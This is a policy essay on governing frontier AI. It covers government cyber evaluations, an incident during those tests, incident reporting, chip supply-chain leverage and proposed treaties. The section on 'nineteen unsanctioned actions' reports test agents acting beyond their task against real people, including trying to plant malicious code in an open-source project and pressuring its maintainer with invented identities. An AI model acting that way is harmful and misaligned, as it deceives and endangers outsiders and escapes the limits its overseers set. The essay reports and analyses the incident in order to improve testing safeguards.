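AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test from April 2026. In one, a model has to exploit weaknesses in a computer system to find a hidden item. No model could do the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

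In the second, the model attacks a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete an attack on another network, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

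The tests may overstate the danger because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The tests may also understate the danger, because AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might get further.

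In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent, so the rise from three to six on the first network could be luck. The result on the second network is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

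### The nineteen unsanctioned actions

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

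Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are not good estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents used what it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

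AISI showed that an agent could try to deceive real people over a sustained period without being told to. It did not show how likely this is outside such tests, or whether the agent understood that the people were real. AISI had opened the internet connection itself, so the agents had not escaped from anything.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI is now tightening internet access in these tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works. Other governments that want to test dangerous models will need similar precautions, or their tests could put outsiders at risk.

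### Testers without powers

AISI could change its own procedures after the incident, but it could not order Anthropic to change Mythos 5. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of their twenty jurisdictions, and only one of them, the EU's AI Office, can act on what it finds. The institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, for example, have no enforcement powers. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party.

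The Commons committee wants a new regulator that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. AISI would supply the technical evidence but remain separate, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This partly answers an objection in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which warns that AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator. But a company that knows a test result may lead to a ban has reason to be less open with the testers, even if a different body issues the ban. A legal right of access would only partly solve this, since testers also need help from the developer's engineers.

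The government has not committed to any of this. In its November reply to a different parliamentary committee, it promised neither an AI bill nor a statutory basis for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

### Does information change what developers do?

It may not matter much that testers lack powers if developers fix what the testers find. Developers have reason to do so, because none wants its model to help criminals and a fault discovered by a government could embarrass them. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* offers some evidence that they do. Between two generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement. AISI had worked with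 companies on these safeguards, though the companies would probably have improved them to some extent anyway. AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested.

A more pessimistic view is that the tests only document a race. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, and restricted access to it, when AISI published its results. About five weeks later AISI reported on a stronger version, and Mythos 5 followed in June. Test results might even encourage the race, because governments can treat evidence that one company's model is better at hacking than its rival's as a warning, but customers and investors can also use it to see who is ahead. Testers who need the developers' goodwill may also be less critical. Rif Saurous of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms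 with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Information probably changes what developers do when the fix is inexpensive. A better filter costs little and protects the company's reputation, while a delayed release can lose the company customers. None of these cases shows a developer holding back a model because a foreign government's testers objected. AISI could help settle the question by publishing how many of the vulnerabilities it reports remain when the developer releases the model.

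Test reports are useful to others besides developers. Banks and hospitals can use them to strengthen their defences. After the Mythos evaluation, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A credible finding might also make Washington or Beijing more worried about losing control of AI.

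### The international network and Singapore's institute

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects AISI with its counterparts. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

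The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began joint testing with a pilot in late 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks. They recorded settings such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers, because different settings can produce different scores for the same model. A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Kenya took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

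The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks, as the same department describes in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third joint testing exercise* (2025).

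Singapore's AI Safety Institute shows what a small country can contribute without much access to unreleased models. It wrote a paper for the network on testing complete AI systems. A hospital's chatbot, for instance, combines a model with instructions, documents and other software, and any of these can fail. Singapore also publishes voluntary testing toolkits, and Schwab and colleagues note that its government has committed to testing frontier models itself. Anyone can test an open-weight model or a finished product without a frontier developer's permission, so Washington cannot easily interrupt this work. But these tests reveal little about what the next closed model will be able to do.

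The network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It advises testers to define exactly what they want to measure and to compare the automatic grades with human judgement. It also recommends trying several prompts when measuring a model's full ability, because a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak.

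The guide leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people do something dangerous, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents, and it does not cover how to interpret results. It would therefore have helped AISI only a little with the simulated attacks on networks, and even less with deciding what the July incident meant. The members plan to work on agents next. In an earlier statement, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed on eight principles, such as clear objectives and repeatable methods, but not on whether every test should rest on a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. Ten governments seem to find it easier to agree on how to count correct answers than on what score shows that a model is too dangerous.

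### From test methods to technical standards

A test method can become a formal standard through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC. Each country has one member in ISO, usually its national standards institute. The members nominate experts to a joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The experts draft the standard, and the members comment and vote on it. American and Chinese delegations take part alongside those of countries without frontier capability, and each participating member has one vote.

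Countries with equal votes can still have unequal influence. Many of the experts work for companies, which pay for their time, and a multinational can have employees in several national delegations. A poor country may have a vote but nobody with the time or training to read the drafts. In Europe, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, which also works through national members, writes standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

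Definitions and methods also spread informally. Schwab and colleagues point out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took its definition of a safe system from an ISO and IEC document. The design principles in the network's guide come from a NIST draft on automated testing, so an American agency has already shaped how testers in the other member countries work, before any formal vote.

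Countries without frontier capability have an opportunity to fill gaps in these texts. Schwab and colleagues found that most governments that ask for a safety test do not say what score counts as passing. Only two provisions in their data, one from the EU and one from AISI, call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A pass mark would be more useful to regulators than another guide to testing methods, but developers would have more reason to oppose it.

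### Could poorer states share a laboratory?

Few poor countries could pay for an institute like AISI, but they could share a smaller one. If twenty governments each contributed £400,000 a year, they would have £8 million, roughly what the United States spends on its agency. Their most useful contribution might be testing models in their own languages. The network's members agree that safeguards may work differently in different languages and cultures, and a Californian developer has little commercial reason to check whether its model refuses a dangerous request in Fulfulde, a language of northern Cameroon.

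A shared laboratory could test open-weight models and any model sold to the public. Unreleased models would be harder to get, because a developer may see each additional government as another possible source of leaks. Poorer states could instead design tests for AISI or Singapore's institute to run, and receive the results. In early December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which might make this possible. The value of the offer will depend on whether those countries can choose any of the tests.

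The results also have to be useful. The French institute's paper for the network advises testers with few resources to start from the decision that a test will inform and to try cheap tests first. In a poor country, that decision is usually whether a clinic or ministry should buy a product. Testing the underlying model may not settle it because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, such tests provide very little information about the safety of a product built on the model. Pooled testing would therefore help poor states choose products more than it would help them keep frontier development in check.

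### What a shared incident system would need

Tests before release miss some problems, so governments also need to hear about accidents. According to Schwab and colleagues, an enforceable reporting duty has to say who receives the report, which events require one, how soon it is due, and what happens to those who fail to report. Ten of their twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. The others have rules like these:

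| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Consequence of not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fine |
| Brazil, AI in the courts | Judicial bodies to another state body | Harmful event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective measures |
| India, cybersecurity guidelines | Organisations to the national cybersecurity agency | Events including AI-assisted attacks | 6 hours | None stated |
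| South Korea, finance guidelines | Financial companies to their supervisor | AI incident that could become systemic | "Immediately" | None stated |

The American rules have gaps as well. California's officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did report it under EU rules, but those rules do not require an independent investigation. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US government website during testing. A White House task force then said that developers must report incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer's (2026) *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Those reports will go to American officials,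 so other countries will hear of them only if the US government or the company passes them on.

A shared system would first need a common rule for when to report, one that covers near misses. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. The attempt to plant malicious code in July was a near miss, and the next maintainer might approve the code. The system would also need a body that reads all the reports together. If four developers each saw an agent misuse the same online service in the same month, each case might look minor, and only a body with all four reports would notice the pattern. Schwab and colleagues found no body that does this in any of the twenty jurisdictions.

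Penalties are harder to get right. Without them, companies may not report incidents, but if reports lead to punishment, staff may avoid writing things down. India plans a national incident database with no threat of penalties. A reasonable compromise would be to punish companies for hiding incidents, but not for incidents they report, unless they were reckless. The system would also have to keep some details confidential until the people affected can protect themselves. AISI, for example, told GitHub what had happened on its platform before publishing its account.

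People affected by an attack should also be able to report it, since they may notice it before the developer does. Investigators would then have to get logs from the developer to find out which model was responsible. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. If that unit accepted cases from abroad, a ministry in Cameroon could get help with an attack it couldn't trace on its own.

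## Supply chains and a coalition treaty

Conditions on sale and government tests can miss a model that a developer keeps for its own research, but every frontier model needs chips. Many of the companies that make AI chips, or the machines and materials for making them, are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. If these countries refused to supply a frontier developer, the developer would have to slow down or find another source.

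### What each country could withhold

American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC makes almost all of them, in only a couple of plants, according to MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. To print the smallest circuits, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chain where one region has over 65 percent of the world market.

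Nobody has tried these refusals against an American developer, so the effects below are inferences from how the chain works.

| Country | What it could withhold | Effect on a frontier developer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Finished processors | New chips stop arriving almost at once | Plants in the US and South Korea |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Fewer complete processors once stocks run out | Micron |
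| Japan | Materials and machinery | Chip plants slow down once stocks run out | Varies by material |
| Netherlands | New EUV machines | Chip output stops growing, after a delay | None |
| Netherlands | Maintenance of existing machines | Plants produce fewer usable chips over time | The plants' own engineers |

A refusal would slow a developer without stopping it, because existing data centres would keep running. Suppose a developer normally doubles its computing power every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Together, new chips and better algorithms would make the developer's effective computing power grow sixfold a year. Without new chips it would still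 grow threefold, and the developer would need about 20 months to make a normal year's progress. The delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to try out new algorithms, or shorter, if the developer switches chips from serving customers to training.

A refusal to sell EUV machines would mostly slow the United States, because China already cannot buy them. To slow China as well, the Netherlands would have to stop ASML from selling and servicing its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese chip plants would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

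### How long replacement would take

China's experience is the best available guide. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese companies have since used DUV machines to make AI chips by exposing each wafer several times. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* estimate that only about 40 percent of these chips work, compared with the usual 80 percent. A broker quoted there says the manufacturers cannot shrink their circuits any further with these tools. Chinese suppliers now have over a quarter of their home market for chipmaking tools, up from less than a tenth in 2021, but seven years after the blocked sale, ASML has no competitor in EUV.

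The United States would start from a better position. ASML builds its EUV light source in San Diego and has a large research site in Connecticut. But the mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and the light source alone has over 450,000 parts. If Germany joined the refusal, replacing ASML would probably take the United States many years.

Making more chips domestically would protect the United States if Taiwan refused to supply them, and TSMC has already begun making advanced chips in Arizona. But a plant in Arizona still needs Dutch machines and may need Japanese materials. Domestic production therefore weakens Taiwan's leverage much sooner than it weakens the leverage of a group that includes the Netherlands and Japan. Imported memory is easier to replace than EUV machines because Micron could expand production, though it too would need tools from abroad.

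### What ASML gave the Dutch

*Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, a former head of policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tests whether control of ASML gives the Netherlands power over American decisions. Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials who had negotiated over sales of DUV machines to China between 2022 and 2024. The Dutch agreed to restrict their most advanced DUV machines in January 2023. That October, the US claimed authority over some less advanced ones, and the Dutch brought their rules into line a year later.

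The Dutch seem to have gained less than it first appears. The US restricted its own toolmakers first, but Dylan concludes that Washington wanted those restrictions anyway. ASML also shipped many machines to China before the Dutch controls took full effect, but according to Dylan, Washington had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials found out how much ASML was still shipping, the Dutch government revoked some of the company's export licences.

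The US also had a stronger legal tool in reserve, the foreign direct product rule, which lets the Commerce Department control goods made abroad if American technology or software went into making them. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". The officials gave several reasons for not using it sooner, mainly the value of alliances, but no former American official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

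Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies, would lose more than the middle power from a cut-off, and cannot force it to give in by retaliating elsewhere. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably fails the other two, since ASML depends on American parts and software, and the US could also retaliate through finance or security.

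This evidence is limited because the Dutch wanted to keep selling to China and never threatened to withhold machines from American customers or their suppliers. The US can use its export rules to forbid a sale, but not to force ASML to make one. If the Dutch refused to supply TSMC, the US could cut off ASML's light sources in return, but then nobody would get new EUV machines. That would be very costly for the Netherlands, but it would still slow the race.

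The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would further reduce Dutch freedom. It would give the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools for China, after which the US could impose them itself. The bill originally allowed 150 days, though Hindustan Times reports eight months. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told Bloomberg that such controls must be voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

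The dispute also suggests what a refusal would cost. ASML's finance chief estimates that a full ban on servicing machines in China would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent. China provides only about a fifth of ASML's revenue this year, so refusing the company's other customers would cost far more. ASML's suppliers would bear some of the loss. The company paid them 16 billion euros in 2024, most of it to firms in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

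Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would risk their security as well as their income. All three rely on American military support, and Taiwan's chips are one reason for the US to defend it. If Taiwan withheld them, it would give up part of its protection against China.

A threat is more believable when the demand is small. Forethought suggests that middle powers use their position in the hardware supply chain to secure access to frontier AI. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from a Japanese institute, notes that the United States cannot build military-grade AI alone, and says its partners could use Pax Silica to press for shared standards. Washington could grant either request without giving up the race. A demand to stop developing superintelligence would meet much more resistance, and a single supplier is unlikely to win it.

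### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

In December 2025, authors at Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, proposed a treaty through which middle powers could make that demand together. They intend it as an alternative to the Vassal's Wager of siding with one superpower and hoping that it wins. Members would accept limits on their own AI research and let others verify them. They would also put pressure on countries that stayed out:

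- **Trade restrictions.** Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, and would restrict imports of their AI services.
- **Rising penalties.** As a country's research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.
- **Self-defence.** Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right to use force against it.

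The treaty would set in advance the red lines and the penalty for crossing each, and all members would impose the penalties together. Unlike a nuclear threat, this would give governments smaller steps to take first. It would also spread any retaliation across the membership, so a superpower could not single out the Netherlands as the country that had chosen to act.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Until then a government could sign without paying much or provoking either superpower. The authors consider this threshold high enough to put real pressure on the superpowers but low enough to reach without one. World Bank figures for 2024 give these approximate shares:

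| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Treaty takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17% | 6% | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea | 28% | 9% | No |
| The same, with Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 32% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 7% | 30% | No |
| Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | 6% | 2% | No |

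The EU and India would narrowly qualify. If Germany, France or Italy stayed out, the group would fall short on GDP, and without the Netherlands it would be almost exactly at the threshold. Rich countries find the population condition much harder to meet. If India declined, the EU and its four wealthy partners would need several other very populous countries. This gives poorer states some bargaining power. Cameroon would add about 0.05 percent of world GDP but nearly 0.4 percent of world population, and it could ask for something in return for signing.

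The thresholds are a poor measure of leverage over chips. The EU and India together would bring in ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, but the treaty could also take effect with no major chip supplier among its members. The World Bank does not publish separate figures for Taiwan, the most important supplier, so the treaty would need a special rule to count it.

### How more members might end the race

The paper predicts that each new member will make staying out more expensive, because outsiders lose another market and another set of suppliers. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other, which would then face nearly the whole world alone.

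To illustrate with invented values, suppose racing is worth 10 to the United States, all its foreign trade is worth 40, and an embargo costs it a fraction of that trade equal to the coalition's share of world GDP. An embargo by the EU and India costs about 8, so the US keeps racing. If Japan and the United Kingdom join, the coalition's share rises to 28 percent and the cost to 11, so the US is better off stopping. If China joins the EU and India instead, the cost is about 15.

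If superintelligence looks close and racing is worth 30 to the US, it would keep racing even if every other country joined the embargo. Those countries have only 74 percent of world GDP, so the embargo would cost the US just under 30. The paper agrees that timing matters. It says diplomacy and trade might be enough if a coalition forms early, but predicts that a superpower that believes it is about to win will put up with enormous temporary losses.

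The example leaves out how the embargo would affect the members. The EU and India would have 21 percent of world GDP when the treaty took effect, while the United States and China together have about 43 percent. Isolating both completely would cut the members off from economies twice the size of their own. The members would also lose American AI services and have to rely on their own models and the open-weight models they had already downloaded. Rising penalties reduce this problem because a small coalition can start with limited controls, but limited controls also put less pressure on the superpowers.

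A European company that obeyed the treaty might face penalties from China as well as the United States. China now threatens to heavily punish foreign companies that break a contract to obey another country's sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It could also further restrict exports of critical raw materials.

Either superpower could also deal with members one at a time. Washington might offer the Netherlands an exemption from the MATCH Act, or India a large supply of chips, in return for leaving the coalition. One of the treaty's drafters has conceded that its first version does not address this, and suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties would help hold the coalition together but make governments more reluctant to join.

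The same author thinks the real safeguard is conviction, because a government would be hard to tempt if its leaders believed that even a successful American superintelligence would end their country's independence. That is plausible for one determined government, but the EU alone has 27 national governments. Most of them face an election every four or five years, and the next government may not share that belief.

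### Would any government pay the price?

Leicht calls the treaty admirably honest about what it would take to stop frontier development from outside, but "an outright impossible sell". A member that backed down partway would have made its earlier sacrifices for nothing, and every member would have a lot to gain by defecting. Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal".

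The treaty's supporters dispute that it sacrifices national interests to a global cause. Miotti (2026), the head of ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If that danger is real, the Dutch have the same reason as everyone else to prevent it, and doing so is in their national interest even if they have to give up a lot.

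This still leaves open who should pay. Suppose a Dutch refusal would cost 5 percent of national income and lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Belgium would get the same reduction without refusing anything. Each government therefore does best if the others act, even when all of them believe in the danger. The trade restrictions on non-members are meant to remove the advantage of staying out, but they only work once the coalition is large enough for exclusion to hurt.

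Some country would also have to go first. Gabriel Alfour, who co-wrote the treaty, thinks a single G20 or Western country could once have led a campaign against superintelligence, but he now finds that hard to imagine. Leicht allows that if the next few years go very badly for middle powers, those in the chip supply chain might feel they have no choice but to use their leverage. By then, however, the superpowers may be close enough to superintelligence to ignore an embargo.

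### The danger of war

The self-defence clause is the most dangerous part of the treaty. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. Members could agree to treat it as one, but the country they attacked would not have to accept their interpretation.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that, whether or not there is a treaty, great powers will use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. Delaney examines the grounds for this forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. If the forecast is right, a treaty with published red lines could make war less likely, because everyone would know in advance what would provoke an attack. If it is wrong, the treaty would introduce a threat that nobody had planned to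 make.

The threat would also come from the weaker side. India and one EU member, France, have nuclear weapons, but neither is likely to risk its cities over a training run whose purpose it cannot confirm. A superpower that took the threat seriously might strike first, or offer one member protection in return for leaving the coalition. The treaty's author replies that force is for the worst cases, and that stronger economic measures could slow the superpowers while members prepared a more serious military deterrent. But this would also give a superpower a reason to act before the members were ready.

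### A draft that starts with Washington and Beijing

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the United States and China first halt the development of superintelligence together, then bring in all other countries. They estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

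The two proposals are partly compatible, because the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty could use MIRI's articles on verification. They differ mainly in who has power at the start. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council runs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. These two countries choose the director of the technical body that carries out the agreement, and each can veto that body's decisions. They can also amend the agreement if both consent. Other members of the agreement may suggest amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them.

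The agreement would affect countries far from the frontier. Before a laboratory in Brazil could start a medium-sized training run, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in writing. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The agreement would also allow sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort, against any country that seeks superintelligence, including non-members.

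In return, poorer members would get technical help, share costs with richer members, and have access to supervised computing power for beneficial uses. The council's members would pay the regular budget. A country like Cameroon would gain protection and possibly some computing power, but would have no vote on the rules. The council may admit states with particular leverage over AI, and MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for nuclear material.

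Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, so they describe stages that begin with joint declarations, data sharing and secure communication between officials. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resemble these early steps. A proposal described in Axios' *First look* (2026) also gives the two powers the central role, but its goal is a "verified slowdown" over perhaps a decade instead of a halt.

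### How inspectors could check a limit

Inspectors cannot easily tell how dangerous a model will be before a developer trains it, so MIRI's draft limits the computation used in training. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval, and smaller runs do not. People could keep using most existing models, but developers could not train new ones at anything like the present scale.

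To enforce this, each country would have to move its larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days. The rule covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so a developer could not quickly train a prohibited model on a cluster small enough to escape inspection.

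Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes a small cluster two years to produce now would take the same cluster about 12 weeks two years later. The draft therefore also bans some AI research. Scher and colleagues think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and research bans would be the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

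Governments could find chips by comparing manufacturers' sales records with what owners declare. Satellites can spot data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent by their size, power supply and heat. But satellites cannot show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would need continuing physical access until chips can report reliably on their own use. Countries in the supply chain could help substantially, because TSMC knows how many chips it makes and ASML knows where its machines are.

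A coalition without the superpowers would have a much harder task. It could inspect its own members and count the hardware they export, but it would have no access to American and Chinese data centres. It might have to decide whether to impose an embargo, or even attack, based on satellite pictures and leaks.

Some of the technology needed to verify a treaty may be introduced for other reasons. The Chip Security Act, another bill cleared for the American defence act, would require location tracking for advanced processors, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Because the bill is meant to keep chips out of China, China would be unlikely to accept the same system as neutral evidence unless its own inspectors could check it.

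Past arms control suggests starting with less intrusive measures. Uppsala University (2026) finds that treaties often, though not always, impose closer oversight on more dangerous weapons. It concludes that reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data. Such measures might support a slowdown between governments that partly trust each other. They would not catch a government determined to cheat, which is why MIRI's draft includes much more intrusive measures.

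Even good inspectors can only report a breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that signatories cannot switch off one another's AI, and concludes that the great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputation. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, a signatory could withdraw in time to stay ahead of that country.

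Scher and colleagues mention that, as a stronger safeguard, the two powers could put important AI infrastructure in countries outside the race, which would seize or destroy it if either power left the agreement. A host would need the trust of both powers and enough military protection to survive a dispute between them. The UAE already hosts American data centres, but its break with China and the Iranian attacks make it a doubtful candidate.

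## Taking part in UN processes and AI summits

Cameroon has no chipmaking machines to withhold and no large market to close, but it has one vote in the UN General Assembly, the same as the United States. African countries together have 54 of the 193 votes. Governments with few other means of influence can also attend summits, sign declarations and send people to the committees that draft them. None of this can force a frontier developer to do anything, so its value depends on its indirect effects.

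### What a vote or a signature can achieve

A small country can put a subject on the agenda. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At the start of that week, Norway and Finland, each with under six million people, launched an appeal for control of frontier models. Seven weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a declaration in Paris that cites the appeal. They promised, among other things, to have ways to shut down their models. It is not clear that this changed their conduct, since in August, before either text existed, OpenAI had introduced monitoring that can lead to a pause.

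Countries can also use their votes to create an institution that a leading power does not want. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel published its first report in July, but American policy did not change, and no developer has announced any change in its practices because of the panel.

Governments that help write definitions influence which systems later rules will cover. The Council of Europe's AI convention defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD, which has 38 members, none of them African. The EU's AI Act uses a similar definition. No developer had to change a model because of the wording, but a country that joins the convention now has to accept that wording.

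A voluntary text may also become more useful after an accident. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. When governments met in Paris after the Hugging Face break-in, they could build on these commitments. The Seoul promise had already influenced some companies: Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frontier safety frameworks in February 2025, just as it fell due. However, each company chose its own thresholds and can move them, and Miailhe complains that most have done so.

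### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain called the first summit in the series the AI Safety Summit. None of the next three had "safety" in its title.

| Place and date | Title | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | The US, China and 26 other countries, with the EU, sign a declaration on frontier risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies promise safety frameworks |
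| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the US and UK refuse to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Voluntary declaration, which both the US and China sign |

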